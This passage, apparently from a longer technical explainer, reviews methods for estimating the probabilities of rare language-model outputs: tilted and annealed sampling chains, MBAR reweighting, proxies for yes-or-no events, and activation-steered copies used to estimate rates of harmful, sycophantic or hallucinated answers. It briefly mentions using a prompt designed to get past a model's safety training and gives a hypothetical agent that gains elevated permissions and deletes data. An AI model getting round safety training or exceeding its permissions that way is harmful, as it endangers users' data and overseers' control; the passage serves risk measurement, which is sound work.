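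The weakness of this approach is the small number of units. Dorman and colleagues' sample counts imply ten chains in each direction. For a simple average of ten independent, normally distributed values, a bootstrap interval of this type is about a fifth too narrow, and a nominal 96% interval contains the true value only about 92% of the time. The error may be larger in the far tail, where one or two chains can supply most of the samples. If only one of the ten chains has found a certain kind of story, about 35% of the resampled sets will omit that chain, and the interval for that kind of story will extend down to zero, which correctly reflects how little evidence there is. But neither the bootstrap nor the Gelman–Rubin test can detect that the chains have all missed a kind of story.

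Other researchers resample individual data points. *Accurate calculation of the absolute free energy of binding for drug molecules* describes thinning the simulation data until the points were uncorrelated, drawing 200 bootstrap sets from them, and solving MBAR for each. This gives many more units to resample, but it relies on a good estimate of $g$. A chain stuck among repetitive stories for its entire run may appear to move freely, because its scores vary quickly from one repetitive story to another. The estimated $g$ and the error bar are then too small. For some of the molecules, the researchers also repeated the entire calculation three times and included the differences between runs in the final error, which reveals this problem if the runs get stuck in different places.

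## What did the method find in a small story-writing model?

Dorman and colleagues ran the whole procedure, from tilted chains to reweighted histograms, on TinyStories-8M. Eldan and Li introduced the TinyStories models in 2023 to find out how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. They trained the models on children's stories that a larger language model had written with a limited vocabulary. The 8M version has about eight million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large commercial models have many billions. It can therefore generate millions of completions on a modest budget. Dorman and colleagues used it instead of a toy model with exactly known probabilities, which would have been easier still, because they wanted a case realistic enough to show the practical difficulties.

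### The prompt and the two observables

Every completion was 100 tokens long and followed the prompt about the rhinoceros, which is the opening of a story that the model had not seen in training. The first observable was the automated readability index,

$$\mathrm{ARI}=4.71\,\frac{c}{w}+0.5\,\frac{w}{s}-21.43,$$

where $c$, $w$ and $s$ are the numbers of characters, words and sentences in the prompt and completion together.

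The formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences. A story of 96 four-letter words scores 3.4 if the words are split into eight sentences and 13.4 if they are split into three. Adding 100 characters to one word in a 30-word text raises the score by 15.7 points. A high score can therefore mean advanced prose, missing full stops or gibberish.

Dorman and colleagues counted any score above 15 as 15, partly because people normally use the index as a whole number from 1 to 14. They also did so because some very rare completions had enormous scores, and a chain that reached one of them accepted almost no further edits. Suppose a chain at λ = −1 holds a story that scores 40. Without the cap, it would accept a new ending that lowers the score to 15 about once in 70 billion proposals. With the cap, both stories score 15 and the chain always accepts the new ending. However, the cap also makes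 a story at 16 indistinguishable from one at 40 in the experiment.

The second observable was the completion's log-probability. It needed separate chains because biasing the sampling toward difficult stories does not push the log-probability toward its extremes in the same way.

### The schedule and the budget

For each observable and each tail, every chain went through ten tilts, with 40,000 steps at each. Together, the chains produced 400,000 completions at each tilt, or eight million across all twenty tilts. After removing the burn-in and any tilt that failed the Gelman–Rubin test, Dorman and colleagues added 200,000 ordinary completions and solved for the weights with MBAR.

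Since a tilted step needs only about half as many new tokens as an ordinary completion, the two methods used almost the same number of tokens for each observable:

| | Direct sampling | Biased sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Completions generated | 4.2 million | 8 million from chains, 0.2 million ordinary |
| New tokens per completion | 100 | about 50 in the chains, 100 in the ordinary ones |
| Tokens generated | 420 million | about 420 million |
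| Completions in the readability histogram | 4.1 million | about 7 million |

This comparison slightly favors biased sampling. One set of direct samples can serve both observables, so an analyst interested in both could replace the two direct runs with one twice as long. But doubling the run would only halve the smallest probability it could reach, which is a small gain compared with the differences in the results.

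Choosing the tilts took some trial and error. Very strong tilts leave chains stuck, while weak ones add so little in the tails that the correlation between successive samples outweighs the gain. Dorman and colleagues suggest that for an observable with extreme values of around $10^m$, tilts up to about $\pm10^{-m}$ give good coverage. This rule can't be taken literally for readability, where the maximum score of 15 gives a tilt of about 0.1. That tilt increases the frequency of stories scoring 15, relative to those scoring 5, by a factor of only 2.7. Their slides illustrate tilts ten times as strong. The researchers also say that each new problem will probably need its own experiments.

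For both observables, the overlap between neighbouring tilts met the 0.03 rule.

Dorman and colleagues used roughly one billion tokens to produce their histograms, and estimate that Google's Gemini models process as many in about a second. At the rate Google gave in May 2026, it would take 0.8 seconds. But the comparison covers only one prompt and short completions, and assumes that chains settle as quickly in a large model as in a tiny one.

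### How far into the tails the histograms reach

Many bins in the tails of the direct histograms are empty, but the reweighted histograms have completions across the range. In their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues report estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from biased sampling, seven orders of magnitude below the estimate from a single hit in the direct run. Their summary for general readers describes properties this rare as ones they expect to occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

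Direct sampling would need 10¹⁴ completions to produce such an event once on average. That is 10¹⁶ tokens, about 24 million times the budget in the table. The slides report a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling, based on about a million biased samples, but the experiment generated about eight million, so the improvement is closer to 10⁷-fold. Both improvement factors are only as reliable as the estimate of 10⁻¹⁴.

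In the readability histogram, the stories from direct sampling all fall within the range of difficulty found in the training data. The reweighted curve continues well past that range, so the model gives a small probability to stories harder to read than almost anything it was trained on.

Dorman and colleagues attribute the strongly non-normal shape of both histograms to the dependence between tokens, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than if tokens were independent. In the repetitive texts in the high tail, for example, one repeated syllable makes the next repetition more likely.

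### How precise the tail estimates are

Dorman and colleagues found that, in the tails of both observables, biased sampling gave far narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimated bin heights than direct sampling did.

The size of the advantage depends on which of the two stand-in heights we use for the empty bins. In the direct run, the 96% Wilson interval for an empty bin runs from zero to about 10⁻⁶, so its half-width is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing this by half the height of the smallest occupied bin gives a relative half-width of about 4, if that bin holds one completion. Dividing it by a biased-sampling estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ gives about 50 million. If the biased-sampling estimate is right, the larger figure better reflects how little we can learn about such a bin from the direct run.

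A confidence interval based on the variation between chains doesn't include any error the chains share from not running long enough. To check for this error, Dorman and colleagues recalculated every bin using only the first half of the steps at each tilt and compared the results with the full run. Most bins changed little, but some estimates in the tails changed by nearly as much as their own value.

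That is a large change for this kind of comparison, because the first half is also part of the full run. If the full estimate were a simple average of the two halves, a change equal to the estimate itself would mean that all of it came from one half. MBAR is not a simple average, but here too, much of the height of these bins probably comes from a few visits to the far tail, all in one part of the run.

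Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates could change substantially with more steps but probably have the right order of magnitude. A twofold or threefold error would matter little to someone who wants to know whether an event's probability is near 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹². The check is weaker evidence against larger errors, because a chain that samples only one kind of story for the whole run will give similar estimates in both halves.

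They also found that the changes were about as large as the half-widths of the confidence intervals or slightly smaller, which implies that the half-width was at least roughly as large as the estimate in the worst bins. Based on this comparison, Dorman and colleagues recommend using a larger computing budget to run longer chains rather than more of them. More chains would reduce only the random variation, while longer chains would also reduce the error from chains that have not settled.

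### What the rare stories look like

To see what the model writes in the high tail of readability, Dorman and colleagues generated another 2.1 million completions on the same schedule, with half as many steps per tilt. They plotted readability score against log-probability for each completion from a strong tilt toward difficult text.

Among most of the completions, harder stories were slightly less probable, as one would expect from the training data. But a separate group had scores far above the training range and also high log-probabilities. Many of these stories were extremely repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend named "Trurururu", whose name grows longer each time it appears until the story ends in more than fifty repetitions of "ru".

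No person would write this, and nothing like it was in the training data, yet the model assigns it a higher probability than many sensible stories. The repetition is unlikely to start, but once started it is likely to continue. If the model gives each further "ru" a probability of 0.99 after several in a row, fifty more multiply the probability of the text by 0.6. Fifty ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/2 each would multiply it by about 10⁻¹⁵. Such stories are still rare because there are so few of them, like the all-heads sequence of coin tosses.

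Dorman and colleagues suggest that outside the range of its training data, the model falls back on simple patterns such as repetition, which keeps the text reasonably probable. This is plausible, but the readability formula also helped select these stories. The syllables form one very long word, and the formula favors long words more than almost anything else. A tilt toward another kind of unusual text might produce few repetitions.

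It is also unclear what share of the base model's difficult stories are repetitive. Chains that got stuck in repetitive text may have recorded the same few stories many times. A chain that moved more freely might have found more stories with long, unpunctuated sentences. The experiment does show that the model can write these strings and gives them high individual probabilities, because anyone can compute the probability of a given text directly.

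### Repeated tokens as a warning sign

A developer might want to stop very difficult stories before they reach a reader. The readability index is awkward for this purpose because it needs several complete sentences, by which time the model has written most of the story. Dorman and colleagues looked for a cheaper quantity that a program could watch during writing, and chose the number of consecutive repeats,

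$$\mathrm{Repeats}(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}[x_{t+1}=x_t],$$

which counts the positions where a token is the same as the one before it. "A big big forest" has one repeat, and a run of fifty identical syllables has 49. Many software libraries for language models already include an efficient version of this count.

The stories with the highest readability scores often had many repeats, so a program could stop the model early, for example after the tenth repeat. Without biased sampling, a developer would have had almost no examples to discover this connection from.

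The count would miss stories that score high for other reasons. A story with one endless sentence may have no repeats to count, and a loop that alternates between two tokens has none. Dorman and colleagues offer the count as an illustration and did not measure how many difficult stories it would catch or how many acceptable ones it would stop. An analyst could use the importance weights to estimate both rates for the base model from the same completions.

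### Four more prompts

Dorman and colleagues then tested whether the tilts that had worked for the rhinoceros prompt would also work for other stories. They ranked the validation stories longer than 272 tokens by readability and chose the easiest, the hardest, and the two that divide the list into thirds. They repeated the readability experiment for the opening of each story, with the same tilts but half as many steps per tilt.

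Biased sampling reached further than direct sampling in seven of the eight tails. The exception was the low tail (unusually easy text) for the prompt two thirds of the way up the list, where the reweighted histogram gave no estimates beyond those from direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues think a different schedule might have helped, but they did not test one.

Choosing a schedule by hand would be impractical for thousands of prompts, so Dorman and colleagues propose an automatic rule that moves on to the next tilt only when the Gelman–Rubin statistic has fallen below a threshold. The rule would spend more steps where chains move slowly, but, like the statistic itself, it could not detect kinds of text that every chain has missed. All five prompts also come from the same collection of children's stories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the schedule would behave with a different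 type of model or prompt.

### No reference values for the deepest bins

The direct run can check the reweighted histogram for TinyStories-8M only where it has completions of its own, down to probabilities of around 10⁻⁶. From there to 10⁻¹⁴, the only evidence is internal checks that all use the same chains. If those chains missed a common type of difficult story, the true probabilities would be higher than the estimates.

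Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the readability experiment in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* and examined how well its errors can be measured. They divided the scores from −8 to 15 into 80 bins and used 6.68 million completions, which they describe as matching the original experiment. Even with the tilts, 16 bins stayed empty. They then estimated the variance of each bin's height by resampling whole chains, and examined how reliable those variance estimates were.

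The variance could be determined to within 20% for only 38 bins, all between scores of about −2.5 and 9. Further out, the uncertainty in the variance rises sharply, so the error bars themselves are poorly known for a story with a score of 14, the standard example of a failure in this model. A narrow interval there could just mean that the few chains that reached the bin happened to agree.

Re and colleagues also made the estimates slightly more precise without sampling more completions. At each point in a sampled story, a small statistical model uses the number of characters, words and sentences so far to predict the chance that the finished story will fall in a given bin. The estimator averages this prediction over every token the language model might have written next, instead of using only the one it did write. This reduced the variance by a median of 12%, about the same reduction as 900,000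 extra completions would have given, and made a typical interval about 6% narrower. The change requires the language model's next-token probabilities, which the original method does not need when it is applied to readability.

The procedure's more efficient use of completions doesn't show whether its answers are correct this far into the tail. Checking that requires a test on a problem with known probabilities.

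## What are the trade-offs in aiming at rare outcomes?

Biased sampling requires choices that direct sampling does not. An analyst has to decide how strong the tilts should be, how closely to space them, how long to run each chain, how to edit the text and which score to tilt toward. A setting that improves one thing usually makes another worse, and a poor combination can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. In the one published test of the annealed method against known probabilities, three of the five estimates were zero.

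### How strong should the tilt be?

A strong tilt reaches further into the tail, but it also makes a chain less likely to leave an extreme text. Suppose a chain has reached a story that scores 15, and replacing its extreme passage would lower the score to 5. The chain accepts such an edit about once in 150 proposals at λ = −0.5, once in 22,000 at λ = −1, and once in 485 million at λ = −2. Dorman and colleagues ran 40,000 steps at each tilt. Smaller edits near the end of the story may still be accepted, but in a repetitive text they often replace one repetition with another.

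Chains in the story experiment often stayed at one text for a long time. Long stays aren't errors in themselves, since a chain should spend more time at texts with a higher tilted probability, but they make the estimate depend on very few visits. If only one of ten chains finds a certain story and stays there for half the run, the story's estimated share is 5%, based on a single visit.

When a tilt is too strong for the chains to converge, the Gelman–Rubin test often detects the failure, but the analyst then loses every sample from that tilt. Re and colleagues used 6.68 million completions to match the original readability experiment. That is exactly the total if two of the twenty tilts failed the test, leaving 18 tilts with 360,000 completions each, plus 200,000 ordinary completions. If so, a tenth of the chains' computation went to tilts that were too strong.

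*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) offers some theory on why chains get stuck. It studies chains that replace one token at a time, using models that fill in missing words. It proves that at high temperature, when tokens influence one another only weakly, the number of steps a chain needs to approach its target distribution grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. At low temperature, under another condition on the model, the chain takes exponentially long to leave a group of texts with similar meanings. In the paper's experiments, the change between the two regimes was fairly sharp. These results don't carry over directly to the story experiment, which used different models and edits, but low temperature resembles a strong tilt in that both make moves to less favoured texts rare.

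Weak tilts avoid this problem but may not repay the cost of using a chain at all. Consider a tilt so weak that the chain accepts every edit, and suppose the cut can fall anywhere in a 100-token text. Each edit replaces the last token, but only one in a hundred replaces the first. If the tokens are independent and we want to know how often a certain rare word appears, the statistical inefficiency is

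$$g=1+\frac{2}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\frac{100}{j}-1\right)\approx 9.4,$$

because token $j$ survives an edit with probability $1-j/100$. An edit requires about half as many new tokens as a fresh completion, so the chain needs nearly five times as many tokens as direct sampling for the same precision. The tilt therefore has to make the word about five times as common just to break even.

A good tilt lies between these extremes, but the published guidance on choosing one is weak. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilts up to about $\pm10^{-m}$ for scores of around $10^m$. Under this rule, adding 1,000 to every score would make the suggested tilt much weaker, even though the tilted distribution would be unchanged because the extra factor cancels in the normaliser. The spread of the scores is a better guide than their size. If φ is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, a tilt of λ moves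 its mean by |λ|σ standard deviations, so reaching five standard deviations takes a tilt of about 5/σ.

Even this is only a starting point, because the spread of scores changes with the tilt. In the 100-token example from earlier sections, where φ counts rare words, the base standard deviation is 1. Under the normal formula, a tilt of λ = −2.40 should move the mean by 2.4 standard deviations, but the actual shift is nine. An analyst would do better to run a short trial, plot the scores at each tilt and adjust.

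### How closely should the tilts be spaced?

MBAR, the method that combines the samples, requires neighbouring tilted distributions to overlap. If two of these distributions are normal with the same spread, the usual minimum overlap of 0.03 corresponds to means about four standard deviations apart. At that distance, estimating the ratio of their normalisers to within 10% takes around 2,700 independent texts from each distribution, according to Shirts and Chodera's error formula. It takes about 240 at two standard deviations and about 50 at one.

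These savings are smaller than they appear. Halving the distance between tilts doubles their number, the errors in successive ratios add up, and every tilt needs its own burn-in. Going from four standard deviations to two is clearly worthwhile, but going much closer mostly spreads the same budget over more chains, each with less time to settle. Dorman and colleagues propose choosing the tilts automatically to meet targets for the range of scores and the overlap, though they chose theirs by hand.

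Spacing the tilts more closely also can't supply texts that the model doesn't produce. Suppose again that nearly all completions score 5, one in a million scores 15, and none score in between. At λ = −1.4, the rare group should make up about 55% of the tilted distribution. Neighbouring tilts contain the same two groups in slightly different proportions, so their distributions overlap well. But a chain at 5 reaches 15 only if the base model proposes such a text, which takes about a million edits if the proposals resemble fresh completions. Once there, the chain accepts a return to 5 about once in 1.2 million proposals. The story experiment used 400,000 steps for each tilt, in which we would expect less than one crossing in either direction.

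Annealing works when the model can write texts with intermediate scores, each a reasonably probable edit of the last. For example, a story can become harder to read as its sentences grow longer one by one. Many failures that matter may have no such intermediate texts.

### Longer chains or more of them?

With a fixed budget, an analyst can run a few long chains or many short ones. Dorman and colleagues favour longer chains, because adding chains doesn't reduce the statistical bias left over from the starting text.

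Suppose, for example, that the budget for one tilt is 400,000 steps, every chain starts three standard deviations from the tilted mean, and the effect of the start shrinks to about a third every 1,000 steps. After we discard the first tenth of each chain, the random error in the estimated mean is about 0.07 standard deviations, however we divide the budget. With ten chains, the remaining bias is about 0.0015 standard deviations, which is negligible. With a hundred chains of 4,000 steps, the bias is 0.56 standard deviations, more than seven times the random error. Comparing the chains would not reveal this bias, because all hundred are off in the same direction.

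Annealing reduces this bias. If the chains start half a standard deviation away instead of three, the bias with a hundred chains falls to about 0.09. But annealing takes longer, because the stages run in order. Each chain in the story experiment made 400,000 edits in succession, or roughly 20 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take more than two days, and extra computers could not shorten it. Separate chains for each tilt could finish in a tenth of the time, but they would not have the better starting texts that annealing provides.

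The advice to prefer longer chains applies only if the chains are still moving. If each one settles on a type of text while the tilt is weak and then can't leave it, running it longer gives no information about the other types. Each chain then provides only one independent observation of the balance between types. A type that each chain has a 10% chance of settling on would be missing from all ten chains 35% of the time, but almost never from all of a hundred. When chains are frozen on different texts, it is therefore better to run more of them than to run them longer, and better still to use parallel tempering to get them moving again.

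### Changing the beginning of a text

Each edit rewrites the text from some point through to the end, so the beginning rarely changes. In the calculation for weak tilts, the first ten of the 100 tokens account for two thirds of the correlation between successive texts. A strong tilt makes the beginning even harder to change. For example, if a text has ten rare words spread evenly, an edit that rewrites the second half discards five of them, and the new ending contains only half a rare word on average. At λ = −2.40, the chain accepts such an edit about once in 2,200 proposals, and edits that reach further back are even less likely to be accepted.

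The beginning of an output often determines the rest. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, give the example of a mathematical proof that can follow either of two strategies. The model chooses one early, and most later tokens follow from that choice. If the choice comes at token 60 of a 3,000-token proof, a random cut reaches back to it only 2% of the time. The chain's other edits only revise details within the same strategy.

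Their remedy is to choose the cuts less evenly. At each position they measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when several continuations are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. They cut most often where the entropy has just risen sharply, because it tends to stay high for several tokens after an important choice. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of steps this chain needs grows with the number of decisions in a text, whereas with evenly chosen cuts it can grow with the number of tokens.

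The acceptance rule must correct for the uneven cuts, because the same cut may have different probabilities in the old and new texts. Zhou and colleagues report that uneven cuts gave better accuracy than even cuts on mathematics, programming and science problems, using models with up to about eight billion parameters. They aimed to improve answers rather than estimate the probabilities of rare ones, so nobody yet knows how much uneven cuts would help in a tail. Uneven cuts would also require the model's next-token probabilities.

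Dorman and colleagues list several other ways of proposing edits, none of which they tried:

- An infilling model, which writes a missing passage between two given ones, could change the opening of a story and keep its extreme ending.
- The base model could write new endings under a modified prompt that encourages the rare behaviour, such as one designed to get past its safety training.
- A smaller, cheaper model could write the endings, leaving the large model only to compute their probabilities.

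With all three, the acceptance rule has to correct for every difference between the proposal and the base model, and these differences add up over a long ending. Suppose the log-probabilities that a small and a large model give each token differ randomly by about 0.3, independently for each token. For endings of 50 tokens, the chain would accept only about 13% of the proposed edits, even with no tilt. The small model would save money only if its tokens were cheap enough to make up for the rejections.

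### When the event either happens or doesn't

With a yes-or-no event, such as whether a completion contains a certain password, the tilt cannot favour partial progress. Suppose the base model writes the password once in 100 million completions. A tilt with $e^{-\lambda}=10^8$ gives a distribution in which half of all completions contain it. Among texts without the password, however, the chain accepts every edit, just as it would with no tilt, so it finds the password only when the base model happens to write it, after something like 100 million edits. It then stays among texts with the password for about as long.

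Dorman and colleagues therefore distinguish the target observable, which the analyst wants to know about, from the biasing observable, which steers the chain. Their experiments used the same observable for both. For an event such as an unsafe answer, they suggest steering with a graded proxy, such as the number of words that suggest the text may be unsafe. Reweighting still gives the probability of the actual event, because the importance weights correct for whatever score the chain used.

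In principle, the perfect proxy is the probability that a text will end in the event given what the model has written so far. Yang and colleagues explain that nobody can use it directly because computing it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, can write about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. Before the model has written anything, this proxy is also the same probability that the analyst is trying to estimate. One could train another model to predict it, but the training would need examples of the event, which are scarce.

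A practical proxy is therefore imperfect, and Yang and colleagues argue that some imperfections are much worse than others. In their example, an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. A proxy that flags any delete command also picks out harmless attempts by agents without those permissions. This wastes samples but does little other damage, because a separate check can exclude the false alarms. A proxy that misses one way of deleting data is more dangerous, because it steers sampling away from part of the event.

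Suppose failures come in two kinds. The proxy gives very high scores to the first kind, which makes up 30% of the total failure probability, but scores the other 70% like ordinary text. A strong tilt makes ordinary text rarer than it is under the base model. In the 100-token example at λ = −2.40, a text with one rare word becomes about 1,250 times less common. The chains would therefore sample many failures of the first kind and almost none of the second, and they would all give similar estimates, at less than a third of the true value. With unlimited samples the estimate would still converge to the true value, but no realistic run would come close.

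Strong tilts also make texts that exploit the proxy more likely. Suppose the model writes a dangerous answer once in 100 million completions and a meaningless list of alarming words once in a million. If both get the same score, the tilt preserves the ratio of 100 lists to each dangerous answer, so dangerous answers make up about 1% of the sampled tail. If the lists score five points higher, a tilt of λ = −1 raises the ratio to nearly 15,000 to 1. Reading the samples would quickly reveal this problem, but not the missing 70% in the previous example, since those texts never appear.

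Yang and colleagues' method trains an altered copy of the model and samples from it. To measure the effect of a mismatch between the event the copy is trained for and the event being estimated, they trained a copy to produce the word "connect" more often and used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was smallest when the event was the appearance of "connect" itself, and it grew when other words also counted or when the text had to contain additional words.

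Methods differ in how they depend on their proxy. Liu and colleagues use a score only to decide which partly written texts get more continuations, and they prove that their estimate is statistically unbiased for any score. A bad score makes the estimate noisier, and a run can still return zero, but the errors average out over repeated runs. A tilted chain run for a finite length is not guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate.

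### A test against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the annealed method on events with known probabilities. They had GPT-2 Small continue the prompt "Once upon a time" for ten tokens, and each event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the completion. The five tokens they chose, most of them word fragments, had probabilities from about 6 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 70 million. They calculated these reference values by averaging the model's next-token probabilities over about a million ordinary texts.

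A token either appears or doesn't, so they steered the chains with a graded proxy, which was the log probability that the base model gave the target token, averaged over the ten positions. A text scores highly if its wording makes the target likely, whether or not the target appears.

For each token, the researchers ran ten chains through ten tilts from 0.1 to 1.0 in size, with 1,219 steps at each tilt. With 6,090 ordinary completions and the ten starting texts, this gave 128,000 texts per token. They used the same burn-in and Gelman–Rubin threshold as in the story experiment. They also used the same schedule for every token and did no tuning.

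| Target | True probability | Hits expected from 128,000 direct samples | Share of sampled texts with the target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for "mere" was within 3% of the true value, and the one for "atten" was about 35% too low. For the other three tokens, the chains never produced the target, so the estimates were zero.

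Yang and colleagues conclude that a chain making local edits can have difficulty finding isolated groups of texts when the event is very rare. They also warn that chains may miss an event entirely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test. The bootstrap fails too, because resampling chains with no hits gives an interval that contains only zero. Applying the rule of three to the 6,090 ordinary completions in the pool gives a valid upper limit, but that limit is about 5 in 10,000, far above any of the three probabilities.

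The failure is real, but its cause is less clear. The share of texts containing "mere" was only 1.7 times its base probability, and the share containing "atten" was 5.8 times. These are averages over all ten tilts, so the strongest tilts probably did better, but the increases are still tiny for a method designed to reach events millions of times rarer than ordinary ones. To get one expected hit, the chains would have had to make "iminary" four times as common, "sembly" 66 times and "soDeliveryDate" 540 times. A sixfold increase would have produced about 1.3 expected hits for "iminary" and practically none for the other two, so the zeros are roughly what a weak tilt would give.

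A weak tilt is more plausible because the proxy averages over ten positions. If some wording makes the target a thousand times as probable at one position, the score rises by only 0.69, which doubles the probability of the text at the strongest tilt. Summing the ten values instead of averaging them would have had the same effect as making every tilt ten times stronger.

This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, not a finding of the test. A stronger tilt might have left the chains stuck. Dorman and colleagues' rule of thumb would suggest even weaker tilts for scores around −10, so the schedule was not unreasonable by published standards. The token budget was also small. The chains and ordinary samples generated about 700,000 tokens per target, compared with 420 million per observable in the story experiment.

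Some of the failure may still come from the method itself. The proxy can guide a chain toward wording that makes the target more likely, but the base model still has to generate the target. A fragment like "iminary" is presumably far more likely after "prel" than anywhere else, so a strong tilt might produce "prel" first and then "iminary". The token "soDeliveryDate" looks like website code, and few stories that begin "Once upon a time" will lead up to it. If no reachable wording gives it a reasonable probability, the chain can produce it only through a very unlikely draw, as in direct sampling.

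The altered models that Yang and colleagues trained with the proxy produced each target in at least a sixth of their texts, so the proxy did contain useful information. Repeating the chain test with longer runs and tilts ten times stronger would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the share of texts containing the target rose steeply, the original tilt was too weak. If the chains froze or still never produced the target, the problem would be how they edit text.

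The test doesn't show that the story model's estimates down to 10⁻¹⁴ are wrong, because readability changes gradually and the tilted chains did produce texts across most of the readability range.

### The cost on a large model

The story experiment used about a billion tokens for one prompt and two observables. Yang and colleagues timed GPT-2 Small at 0.0046 seconds per ten-token text on a single A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, a billion tokens would take about five days. Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, took 0.050 seconds per text, so a billion tokens would take 58 days. A company's production systems would be much faster than this research code, but the timings show how quickly computing time rises with model size.

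Dorman and colleagues argue that the expense is modest compared with what developers already spend training and running their models. Their argument is convincing for a single prompt, but a thousand prompts would need about a trillion tokens, roughly what Google processed every 14 minutes at its May 2026 rate. A large developer studying a serious risk could still afford that, but it would be a major expense for a university group.

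Longer texts would require even more computation. Eight million edits to 100-token stories require about 400 million new tokens, but the same number of edits to 10,000-token transcripts of an AI agent's work would require about 40 billion. The chains would probably also need more steps, because a random cut would reach the first token only once in 10,000 proposals. If another model had to score every edited transcript, it would also have to process 80 billion tokens. The analyst can avoid much of that scoring computation by steering the chains with a proxy that needs little compute and applying the more compute-intensive judge only to a selection of the finished texts.

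Published tests of the annealed method used only TinyStories-8M and GPT-2 Small, so they don't show whether the number of steps stays manageable on a large model. Related work by Zhou and colleagues, among others, used models with up to eight billion parameters but measured only the share of problems solved.

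## Can an altered copy of the model do the biased sampling?

An annealed chain leaves the base model unchanged and steers its output by accepting or rejecting edits. An analyst can instead alter a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, then sample whole texts from it in the ordinary way. Each text is an independent draw, so the method has no burn-in and no chain that can get stuck, and the sampling can be split across many computers.

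The copy's texts still need importance weights. If a text $y$ has probability $p(y)$ under the base model and $q(y)$ under the copy, its weight is

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\prod_{t}\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and all the tokens before position $t$. Each model's next-token probabilities add up to one at every position, so the weight contains no unknown normaliser and the analyst doesn't need MBAR. But the analyst does need those probabilities from both models, and usually the base model's internals as well, to make the copy. A chain tilted toward difficult text needs only completions.

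### Scarcity and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into two parts. Let μ be the event's probability under the base model, $r$ its probability under the copy, and $N$ the number of texts. The squared relative standard error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{y\in E}\frac{p(y\mid E)^2}{q(y\mid E)}-1,$$

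where $E$ is the set of texts that make up the event. The term $(1-r)/r$ measures scarcity, and it shrinks as the copy produces the event more often. The term with χ² measures how uneven the weights are. It is zero if the copy makes every text in the event more probable by the same factor, and it grows if the copy neglects some of them.

If the weights are even, a copy that produces the event in half its texts needs 100 texts for a relative standard error of 10%, however rare the event is under the base model. In the 100-token example with rare words, the tilted model at λ = −2.40 needed about 540 texts for the same precision. It would have needed about 80 with even weights, so the uneven weights account for the other 460.

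Much worse cases are possible. Suppose a failure can happen by two routes, which account for 20% and 80% of its probability under the base model. The copy fails in half its texts, but only one in 100,000 of those failures follows the more probable route. A run of 1,000 texts then has about 500 failures, and in 199 runs out of 200 none of them follow that route. In such a run, if the failures all have the same weight, the estimate is about a fifth of the true probability, even though the relative standard error calculated from the sample is only about 3%.

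In the remaining run, one text that takes the neglected route has so much weight that the estimate is about 160 times too high. These errors cancel over many runs, so the method has no statistical bias, but nearly every analyst would report a number five times too low. By the formula, χ² is about 64,000 and the true relative standard error is about 1,100%. Analysts could not see the problem in their own samples, because 500 equal weights look like a perfect result. Drawing more texts from the same copy would help only after hundreds of thousands of draws. A second copy, altered in a different way, might expose the problem sooner by giving a different estimate.

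### Steering the activations

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by activation steering. A language model computes layers of internal numbers, called activations, before it produces next-token probabilities. Steering shifts these activations in a direction associated with a chosen behaviour, and the size of the shift is adjustable. A larger shift makes harmful answers less rare, but also moves the copy further from the base model and makes the weights more uneven.

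Two more settings bring the copy back toward the base model. The sampling program can mix the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. If the base model makes up half of the mixture, no single ratio in the weight can exceed 2, but the weight can still reach about a million over 20 tokens. The program can also switch to the base model partway through an answer. Every later ratio is then 1, so only the tokens before the switch make the weights vary.

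Angell and colleagues chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. They generated answers under random settings, weighted the harmful ones, and picked the settings that made those weighted answers most probable. This brings the copy's answers as close to the base model's own harmful answers as the available settings allow. But a kind of harmful answer that none of the random settings produced does not affect the choice. They tuned the settings on 10% of the requests and used them for all requests.

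Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their direct-sampling experiment. For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from the altered copy and compared the weighted estimate with the rate of harm among 10,000 direct answers. The two generally agreed. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and say that 500 samples are enough for probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, direct sampling has a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers in 500 tries. In a separate comparison, 1,000 direct answers per request included no harmful ones for many requests where 500 weighted answers gave a nonzero estimate.

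They also measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts). For each trait they used 20 leading but harmless questions and two models, with another language model as the judge. Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size, and the advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

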